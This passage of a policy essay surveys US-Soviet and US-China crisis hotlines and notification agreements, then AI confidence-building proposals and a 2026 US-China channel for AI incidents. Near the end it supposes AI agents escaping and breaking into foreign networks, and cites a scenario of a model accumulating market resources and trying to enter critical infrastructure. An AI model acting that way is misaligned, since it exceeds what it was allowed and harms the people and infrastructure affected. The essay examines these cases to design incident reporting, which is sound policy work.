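The United States and China built their links much later. They began negotiating after a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait in 1996, and in April 1998 they announced a secure telephone line between their presidents. In the early 2000s American officials proposed a second line, between the defense ministries. The two governments agreed on this Defense Telephone Link in February 2008 and added video in 2015. A cybercrime hotline followed in 2016. The next year General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his Chinese counterpart, General Fang Fenghui, signed an agreement for regular talks between their staffs. American officials told the US military's Pacific Command that direct communication between three-star officers would reduce the risk of miscalculation.

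A caller reportedly has to give 48 hours' notice to use the Defense Telephone Link. The link can be used for a planned conversation during a long dispute, but it would be nearly useless in a false alarm like that of 3 June 1980, which lasted little more than half an hour.

Delay is only part of the problem. The table follows the record in Freeman and McFarland (2026), *Seatbelts for Speeders*, an article by two American specialists on China for the defense website War on the Rocks.

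| Year | Event | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft accidentally bomb China's embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days and suspends military contacts |
| 2001 | A US Navy spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | The ministry waits 12 hours to answer |
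| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | Americans ask for it back by radio | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Chinese leaders fear an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, calls his counterpart | The counterpart takes the call |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try to reach their counterparts | They cannot get through |
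| 2023 | The US military shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin requests a call on the defense link | Defense Minister Wei Fenghe refuses |

Not all of these were hotline calls. In 2001 the ambassador telephoned from inside Beijing. Washington also reportedly tried the leaders' line, without success, and Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, remarked that when very difficult issues arose it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone. In 2016 the Americans used ordinary ship's radio and apparently never tried the defense link.

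The defense link that failed in 2023 had worked in 2020, when Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis with China before the election. Milley knew what to say because participants in unofficial talks had already told the Pentagon that Chinese leaders were worried. Freeman and McFarland think Beijing welcomed the call because it feared imminent American action and wanted to know Washington's intentions. After the balloon incident in 2023, the Americans wanted to talk, but China's defense ministry replied that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

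In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to communicate but their equipment delayed them, so a better line was the right solution. The equipment between Beijing and Washington has mostly been adequate, but it is unclear whether anyone with authority is willing to use it.

Part of the reluctance may come from how the Chinese system makes decisions. According to Freeman and McFarland, junior officials have little authority and risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government. Nobody wants to speak until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. If this explains most of the silences, new equipment could help after all. Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, has proposed a text link that would let an official confirm receipt without sending a formal reply. The American side would at least know that its explanation had arrived,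 without the Chinese official committing Beijing to anything.

Freeman and McFarland also report a strategic explanation, which new equipment would not address. Chinese military writers have described crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a leader who explains his intentions too early gives up some of that leverage. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that China, as the weaker military power, cannot act as openly as the United States. Moscow was closer to Washington's equal when it used its hotline. According to Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, Beijing gives reassurance a lower priority than building up its ability to retaliate and keeping that ability secret.

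### The memorandum of 2026

The latest attempt to improve these links began in November 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he and his Chinese counterpart, Admiral Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels (AP, *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*). Ten months later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention*, 2026). The two governments announced a separate channel for AI incidents at the same time. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

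U.S. and Chinese officials held crisis communications talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) called this the working group's fourth meeting. The American side describes the meetings as annual, but the group dates from 2020, so it has missed some years.

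Negotiators were reportedly trying to reach agreement before Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen. Four days before that meeting, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian summary of *South China Morning Post* reporting, reported that divisions within the US administration were slowing the talks. If so, Beijing's reluctance was not the only obstacle.

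The presidents met on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Officers from both militaries met in Shanghai that week to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) lists what they discussed and does not mention the crisis memorandum. As of late November 2026 neither government appears to have announced a signing, so the memorandum is best regarded as a promise. Its terms are not public, and the most important one would be whether an official who receives a call must acknowledge it.

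### Seatbelts for speeders

Specialists say Chinese leaders object that a hotline protects people who take risks, much as a seatbelt protects a driver who speeds. Freeman and McFarland took their title from this objection. American ships and aircraft operate close to China, and Beijing wants them to stop. If a dependable link made a collision less likely to escalate, American commanders could continue these operations at less risk to themselves. By agreeing to rules for encounters, Beijing might also seem to accept the operations as legitimate.

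The objection is coherent, but it depends on how much bolder conduct increases the number of dangerous encounters. Suppose a hotline cuts the chance that an encounter escalates by a fraction *r*, but bolder conduct raises the number of encounters by a fraction *g*. The expected number of escalations is then (1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) times what it was, so the hotline reduces the danger only if *g* is smaller than *r*/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 20%, encounters would have to rise by more than 25% for the hotline to do net harm. If Chinese officials answered only a quarter of the calls, *r* might fall to 5%, and a rise of slightly over 5% would be enough.

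These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the worst case, in which American commanders take more risks because they expect Beijing to answer, and it does not. If they know that nobody will answer, the link gives them little reason to take those risks. Beijing could therefore refuse calls to keep American commanders cautious, though this works only if they notice the refusals and conclude that they cannot rely on the link.

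American officials take nearly the opposite view. Austin's side thought the defense link existed precisely for contingencies like the balloon, and in 2024 a senior Biden administration official said that military communication was especially critical when tensions were high. Freeman and McFarland cite an older case in support of the effort. In 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. It did not ask Beijing whether to take the warnings seriously, and China then entered the war.

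The two authors, however, accept much of the evidence about Beijing's attitude. They advise continuing to negotiate but no longer relying on the results in a crisis. They suggest quieter contacts that neither government would bother to suspend, such as unofficial meetings of retired officers and a nonpartisan American coordinator who would stay in post across administrations. They cite as a precedent the regular talks the two governments kept up from the 1950s, when neither recognized the other. These contacts are slower than a hotline, but the 2020 case suggests they can make a hotline more useful.

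The seatbelt objection is also much weaker for technical accidents, because it concerns patrols that somebody chose to send. The chip that put false missiles on American screens in 1980 would have failed whether or not Washington had a hotline, and the prospect of explaining the fault to Moscow could hardly have encouraged anyone to cause it. If Beijing's main worry is American patrols, it could refuse calls about them and still accept messages about malfunctions without contradicting itself. An agreement would have to define "malfunction" narrowly, since either side might be tempted to describe a provocation as one.

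### Why nobody knows how well hotlines work

Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, said in 1983 that the Moscow link had been invaluable in major crises. He could see the secret record, but outsiders cannot check his judgment because neither government has published a list of the times it used the link. Freeman and McFarland put the number of uses in the dozens. The known cases come from declassified records, memoirs and the press, and governments and former officials have reasons to publicize successes. Failures can also be overrepresented, because journalists soon hear about an unanswered call, while a quiet explanation that prevented a crisis may stay secret for decades.

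Even complete records would not show what would have happened without the call. In 1967 the superpowers might have avoided a clash anyway, since Israel was about to stop fighting. Comparing countries with and without hotlines is also unreliable, because governments whose relations are improving are more likely both to set up a hotline and to settle disputes peacefully. Hotlines and peaceful settlements can therefore occur together even if the hotlines contribute nothing.

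There have also been too few crises to directly compare those with a hotline to those without. Suppose a hotline halved the risk that a serious crisis leads to war, from one in fifty to one in a hundred. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 crises with a hotline and 2,300 without.

Wargames could partly solve this problem. Researchers could randomly assign teams to a simulated crisis with a working link, a broken one or an opponent who does not pick up, and compare how often each group escalates. Players know that nobody will die, so the results would be weak evidence of how likely war is in a real crisis. They might still show whether people with a working link take more risks, which is the part of the seatbelt objection that has been hardest to test using historical cases.

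## Notification agreements and other confidence-building measures

Officials can choose whether to use a hotline, but from 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also signed agreements that required each government to notify the other when a defined event occurred or was about to occur. Most proposals for AI confidence-building measures borrow from these agreements, which vary considerably in how narrowly they define the event and whether the two sides meet afterwards to review it.

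### From accidents to missile launches

The first agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where a working group addressed the problem of accidental war. The U.S. State Department provides the full text under the title *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, but specialists usually call it the Accidents Measures Agreement. Each government must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. It must also do so if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. Both duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and in practice the government that knows about the event makes that judgment. Each side must also announce planned missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction.

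These triggers did not clearly cover the NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The 1979 alarm came from a simulated attack shown on live screens, which is not an unidentified object, and the 1980 alarms came from a failing chip, which is not obviously interference. At most, the alarms fell under a weaker article on "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents". That article requires each side to act in a way that makes the other less likely to misread its actions, but it makes sending information optional. Washington therefore probably broke no rule by leaving the November 1979 alarm unexplained until Brezhnev complained.

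The next agreement dealt with ships. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and aircraft buzzed them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, the historian David Winkler attributed the resulting collisions and scares to the Soviet naval buildup after the Cuban crisis and to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets closer together. Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

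This agreement consists mainly of rules of conduct. Ships must remain "well clear to avoid risk of collision" (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*) and must not hinder the other side's formations. They may not aim guns or missile launchers at each other in mock attacks, and a 1973 protocol extended this protection to nonmilitary ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each navy generally gives three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, the two sides exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

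The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow on 1 April 1988 with a dedicated fax link. The idea grew partly out of consultations between the Reagan administration and Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Other agreements specify most of what the centers must send. Under the centers' protocol, either side may send additional messages as a display of good will, and all messages stay confidential unless both sides agree otherwise.

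Two months after the centers opened, the two governments agreed to notify each other of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever it was heading. The launching government gives the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. According to the text of the agreement, a notice stays valid for four days, during which the government need not report a postponement or cancellation. A further agreement, which took effect in January 1990, requires 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year (NonproArchive, *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, 1990).

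| Agreement | Trigger | Duty | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | A possible nuclear detonation, an unidentified object or interference with warning systems, if it could risk war; some missile launches | Notify immediately; announce the launches in advance | Consultations when both sides agree to them |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Close encounters; actions dangerous to ships or aircraft | Follow the rules of conduct; give three to five days' notice of dangerous actions | Every year |
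| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Whatever other agreements specify | Keep the offices and the link working | At least once a year |
| Launch notifications, 1988 | Any launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | Give 24 hours' notice with date, launch area and impact area | Consultations when both sides agree to them |

The 1988 agreement's trigger for notification is much easier to apply than the 1971 agreement's. Officials know when they are planning a launch, and nobody has to admit a mistake or judge whether an event could lead to war.

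### Evidence that they work

The incidents-at-sea agreement is the only one of these measures with even a rough count of incidents before and after it. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones put serious incidents at more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s and about forty a year by the early 1980s. The agreement probably deserves part of the credit, but the Vietnam War had also ended in the meantime. The navies kept most of their records secret, so outsiders don't know how many encounters there were in each period and can't tell whether the rate of incidents per encounter fell.

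Captains still broke the rules. In April 1980 the USS *Harlan County* went to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the United States alleged six violations in eight days, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). Navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review due in Moscow that May. American and Russian delegations were still holding reviews in 2016 and 2017, after Russia's annexation of Crimea, according to EU Reporter's *INCSEA Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas* (2017).

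The agreement was less useful when one side intended to collide. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, inside waters the Soviet Union claimed. The two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there, a question that rules of seamanship could not settle. They resolved it the following year by agreeing on how to interpret the law of passage.

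Washington and Moscow exchanged more than 25,000 notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Most concerned routine matters such as the movement of a missile, so the total doesn't measure how many crises they prevented. But it shows that staff at both ends had constant practice, which the 1971 agreement never provided.

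A better test came in November 2024, when Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had sent Washington an automatic notice half an hour before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving brief warning through the nuclear risk reduction channel. Russia described the missile as intermediate-range, a class outside the 1988 agreement, so it seems to have sent the notice voluntarily. Although the notice did not protect the people of Dnipro and was not meant to, it gave American officers watching the launch some reason to believe that the missile was not the start of an attack on NATO.

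Notification agreements with narrow triggers can also miss serious incidents. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles or accidental firings. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan, and did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

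On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw an object rising quickly off Norway's coast, where an American submarine might fire a missile. It was larger and flew higher than the rockets they usually saw from Andøya, and it dropped its stages much as a submarine-launched missile would. The warning was passed up the chain of command, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear command briefcase was activated. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, far from Russia, about 24 minutes after launch.

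About five weeks before the launch, Norway's foreign ministry had told neighbouring countries, including Russia, that it would take place between mid-January and early February. The notice reached the Russian government but not the radar crews.

None of the agreements described above applied, because Norway was not a party to them and the 1988 agreement covers ballistic missiles but not research rockets. Norway therefore sent its notice by ordinary diplomatic post, as a courtesy. The notice gave a launch window of more than three weeks, whereas a notice under the 1988 agreement covers four days, so even a crew that had received it would have had to remember it until the launch.

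Such notices get lost because every office that handles them may fail to pass them on. Suppose that five offices, from the foreign ministry to the radar station, must each pass the notice on, and that each does so 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the notice arrives with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. Adding a sixth office, even a careful one, lowers that probability further. The sender cannot tell which notices failed to arrive unless the last person in the chain has to confirm receipt.

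Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and some accounts say he came within minutes of deciding to retaliate. Others point out that relations with Washington were good, that a single missile made little sense as an attack, and that the warning system worked as intended by passing the question up the chain of command. The second view seems more plausible for January 1995, though it depends heavily on the political mood that month.

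The United States and Russia agreed on a good remedy but never put it into use. In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share early-warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would together monitor launch data from both countries' sensors. A second agreement that December extended launch notices to space rockets and most research rockets. It would have covered a launch like Norway's if the launching country had joined or passed on its notices. The two governments had already tried the idea on a small scale over the New Year of 2000, when Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado in case the date change made warning computers fail.

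The permanent center never opened. Negotiators got stuck on whether Russia could tax the American equipment and who would be liable for damage, and then relations deteriorated. Even if the center had opened, a Russian officer who suspected an American attack would have had little reason to trust American data showing that there wasn't one. The center would have been most useful for launches by third countries, which neither side had a motive to lie about.

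### What still runs

New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*), but its notices had stopped in 2023. Russia suspended its participation that February, and the United States stopped sending its own treaty notices, such as those on missile locations, in June. Both governments said they would keep to the 1988 launch agreement.

The United States and Russia apparently still exchange launch notices. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) described the notices in May as continuing "to this day". In August the Russian foreign ministry said that the two countries exchange them reciprocally, according to RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The Accidents Measures Agreement and the agreement on exercises have no expiry date, but it is harder to tell whether both sides still fully observe the agreement on exercises, because the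 messages are confidential.

At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States committed to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" in a joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration sets out no steps. The article also says that China and the United States last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and that Beijing did not follow up because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

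### China and advance notice

Washington and Beijing have their own naval agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998. Officers meet each year, and can call special meetings, to discuss safety at sea and in the air. This resembles the annual review under the 1972 agreement, but the 1998 agreement had no rules for how captains or pilots should behave. The spy-plane collision happened in 2001. The two governments added nonbinding rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015.

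The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The agreement was in force throughout, though China suspended the naval talks under it in August 2022 because of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The Pentagon later reported that risky intercepts had fallen from late 2023, after Presidents Biden and Xi met in California. The talks did not resume until April 2024. Because the intercepts fell before the talks resumed, the likeliest explanation is that a political decision in Beijing led to both.

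China and Russia notify each other of launches under a bilateral agreement, but China and the United States have no such agreement. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, and Japan, Australia and New Zealand complained of short notice, as MarineLink's *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test* (2026) reported. The United States said China had not notified some of the countries concerned and had given the others at most two hours' notice. In August the United States joined 40 other states in calling for at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile and space launches, including the location, missile class and direction of flight, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *США совместно с 40 странами призвали заранее информировать о запусках ракет* (2026).

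Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, replied that the Americans were applying the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code that China had never joined. China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026) quotes him calling the notice a "goodwill gesture" that deserved better than criticism. He was right about the law, but two hours' notice is very little for ships and airliners, or for any government where the notice must pass through five offices, even if it may be enough for an American warning center with a direct line.

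China notified a rival of a planned test even though no treaty required it to. In a crisis, it usually does not take calls from American officials. A planned test is easier to announce because the leadership has already approved both the test and the message.

### Proposals for AI

*AI and International Stability* (2021) gives the fullest early list of AI confidence-building measures. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote it for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They worried that armed forces would rush unreliable systems into service, and that autonomous vehicles from rival countries would interact in ways neither side intended. Their milder proposals include talks between officers and academics, and exchanges about how each country tests its systems. More demanding proposals include marking autonomous vehicles so that a rival can recognize them,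 keeping them out of agreed areas, and promising strict human control of nuclear launch decisions.

Their most developed idea is an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. It would reduce accidental escalation and make it clearer whether a person had intended a machine's actions. Under the 1972 rules, a Soviet captain could signal the bridge of an American ship and get an answer, but if an uncrewed American boat turned across the bow of a Chinese patrol ship, no one aboard could reply. An agreement for such vessels would need rules that engineers can program in, a recognizable signal that the boat is operating autonomously, and an officer ashore whom the Chinese captain can reach. The annual review would have to examine software logs as well as photographs.

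Software may follow such rules more consistently than young officers did in the Barents Sea, but it would also be easier to exploit. A Chinese captain who knows that the boat always gives way can force it to go wherever he likes, so navies will want to keep part of the programming secret. The 1972 agreement had a similar problem, so it regulated ships' outward conduct and not the orders each navy gave.

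*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker et al., 2023) deals with foundation models, the large general models behind systems such as ChatGPT, rather than military vehicles. It reports on a workshop organized by OpenAI and a security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and discusses six measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and systems, marks that show where content came from, joint exercises that include attempts to break a model, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. Most developers are companies, so Shoker and colleagues expect them to carry out many of these measures themselves, whereas no company had any part in the nuclear agreements.

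Governments included some of the military ideas in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States introduced in February 2023 and revised that November. States that endorse it agree to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train the people who use it, test it rigorously and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the November text omitted this. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

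The declaration is a rather weak confidence-building measure. It is not binding, and it has no requirement to give notice of tests or explain accidents and no procedure for complaints. Its value lies mostly in what endorsing states do at home. An armed force that tests its systems properly will have fewer accidents, and the 1971 agreement likewise began with each side promising to maintain its own safeguards. But the declaration would not help a Chinese officer who sees an American drone behave strangely find out why.

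| Proposal | Source | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on autonomous incidents | Horowitz and Scharre | None announced between rivals |
| Marked vehicles and excluded areas | Horowitz and Scharre | None announced between rivals |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Horowitz and Scharre | Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024 |
| Crisis hotline | Shoker and colleagues | The US and China agreed on an AI channel in September 2026 |
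| Incident sharing | Shoker and colleagues | Several leading American developers agreed in 2025 to share information on threats and vulnerabilities |
| Descriptions of models and systems | Shoker and colleagues | Leading developers publish them, in varying detail |
| Marks of origin on content | Shoker and colleagues | China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025; companies elsewhere use a shared technical standard |
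| Joint exercises and evaluations | Shoker and colleagues | American and British government institutes tested models together in 2024 |

Adoption of these measures has gone furthest among companies that already cooperate and between allies, where suspicion is lowest. The two exceptions are the statement on nuclear control and the US–China channel, and neither yet gives a rival the kind of routine information that the 1988 agreement provides.

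### What a rival can see

Launch notices work partly because the other side can check them. Satellites and radars make an unannounced launch obvious and expose a false notice within minutes, without on-site inspection. Much of AI development and use has no such outward sign. A satellite can photograph a data center but not the model being trained there, and an agent's error may leave traces only in a company's logs.

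Nobody has to decide within minutes whether a foreign training run is an attack, so notice of one would mainly ease longer-term fears of falling behind. Notice is more urgent when an agent breaks into a foreign network, because the victim can often see the intrusion but not whether anyone intended it. The Russian radar crew faced a similar problem in 1995, but they could soon tell where the rocket was going, whereas the victim of an intrusion may not be able to tell where the program is heading.

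Suppose a government finds that another country's AI agent has broken into its systems, and thinks accident and attack equally likely. The other government then sends a message calling it an accident. If a government whose agent had escaped would send that message 90% of the time, and an attacker would send it 80% of the time as a cover story, the probability of an accident rises only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If the message must include evidence that only one attacker in ten could fake, the probability rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a promise to notify does little to reassure by itself when the claim is easy to make and hard to check.

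Horowitz and Scharre's proposals avoid much of this problem by relying on what a rival can observe. A captain can see whether a boat carries the agreed mark, keeps its distance or enters a forbidden area, without reading its code. This approach works well for vehicles but offers much less for software that runs in a data center.

Another answer is to let outsiders examine the model, through the measures that Shoker and colleagues describe. A rival's experts can repeat a published evaluation if they can use the model, and in a joint exercise they can see for themselves how it fails. But a detailed account of how a model fails also shows others how to attack it, so governments would probably share old faults, or faults common to both sides' models, well before sharing the most recent ones.

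*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a technical way to verify training runs. Specialized chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, and inspectors would check that the transcript could have produced the saved records. Somebody would also have to track the chips so that a government could not secretly train on undeclared hardware. The scheme is much more intrusive than anything in the 1988 agreement, and no rival states have put it into practice.

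One measure that might suit agent incidents is for a developer to regularly deposit with a third party a short code computed from its agents' logs. After an incident, the developer would release the relevant log, and a rival could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had changed the log since the deposit. This would not prove that the log was complete or accurate to begin with. A state planning an attack could prepare a false log in advance, though it would have to do so before knowing exactly how the attack would go.

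The United States and Russia could send such messages through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they agreed in 2013 to use for notices about cyber incidents as well. The best-known message followed in October 2016, when President Obama warned Moscow against interfering in the American election. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists this as a use of the hotline, while press accounts at the time said it went through the centers. The message was a warning about a deliberate act, and there is no public case of either government using the cyber arrangement to explain an accident of its own.

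With AI, the government may not know about an accident. Under the 1988 agreement, each government gave notice of missile launches by its own armed forces. An AI company's engineer may be the first to see that an agent has escaped, and the news must then pass through managers, lawyers and a domestic agency before a diplomat can notify a rival government. That chain is longer than the one that failed in 1995, and several people in it have reasons to wait. Letting companies contact a foreign government directly would shorten it, but a rival might not believe them, and their own government might not allow it. The practical alternative is a law requiring companies to tell their own government quickly, and an official responsible for deciding at once whether anyone abroad needs to know.

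## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel that their officials can use to warn each other when an AI agent built in one country causes trouble in the other. The agreement followed more than two years of on-and-off talks about AI. The two governments have not yet said publicly who will run the channel or what should prompt its use.

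### From Geneva to the White House

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Soon afterwards, Ruhl (2024) warned in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that diplomats would need to agree on practical measures quickly for the meetings to be "more than a talk shop". The delegations issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

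The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but the two governments described the result differently. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and said that discussions on it would probably begin within four to eight weeks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides were planning the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency for September, about four months after the visit. Quartz (2026) added that Bessent would lead the American delegation.

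Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for the economy, in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described candid and constructive exchanges on AI during consultations that were otherwise about trade. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Trump and Xi accepted the idea at the White House later that week.

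Each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose passage on AI appears in full in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

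| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Both agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Both agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

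"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese ministry, however, wrote "AI" throughout. Most specialists reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who took the American wording literally could conclude that the channel excludes today's models, so the two sides would be wise to agree on one term before they have to translate an urgent message.

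Each government described the channel in a single sentence, which said they had agreed to establish it. Neither said that it already existed, defined an incident or promised to report one. The Chinese ministry listed the planned military memorandum on crisis communication separately, which suggests that the AI channel will be civilian, although neither government has confirmed this.

### What the Shenzhen summit settled

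In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

The presidents met on 19 November. In Xinhua's account, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should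 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions the incident channel. The two governments therefore seem to have left the summit without publicly naming an agency, setting a threshold or giving an opening date for it.

It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. Trump and Xi discussed AI, and either government could call that conversation the exchange. But Bessent had promised talks about how to test models, which is work for specialists, and no public account of the summit describes such a session. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

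### Ruhl's hotline

Christian Ruhl proposed a hotline for both civilian and military AI a few weeks after the Geneva talks. The two governments could build a new line or simply agree to discuss AI incidents on existing lines.

He paired the hotline with an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", modelled on the US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971. Washington and Beijing might notify each other of major training runs and of new military AI systems entering service, as Washington and Moscow did of missile launches. At the time, an executive order required American companies to tell their government about the largest training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so American officials might now have to find out about a run some other way before they could notify Beijing.

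Ruhl offered two scenarios. In one, an American autonomous vehicle loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that the vehicle's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that a model built by a company in a third country is accumulating resources on global stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have only minutes to respond.

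A naval duty officer can explain the stray vehicle, but dealing with the runaway model would require engineers, financial regulators and the companies whose computers it is using. Ruhl wanted hotlines to help leaders manage incidents at the highest level. Leaders could order all these people to cooperate, but they would first have to understand the problem, and a president with only a few minutes available is probably not the best person to receive a technical description of a misbehaving agent.

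### A civilian channel for technical messages

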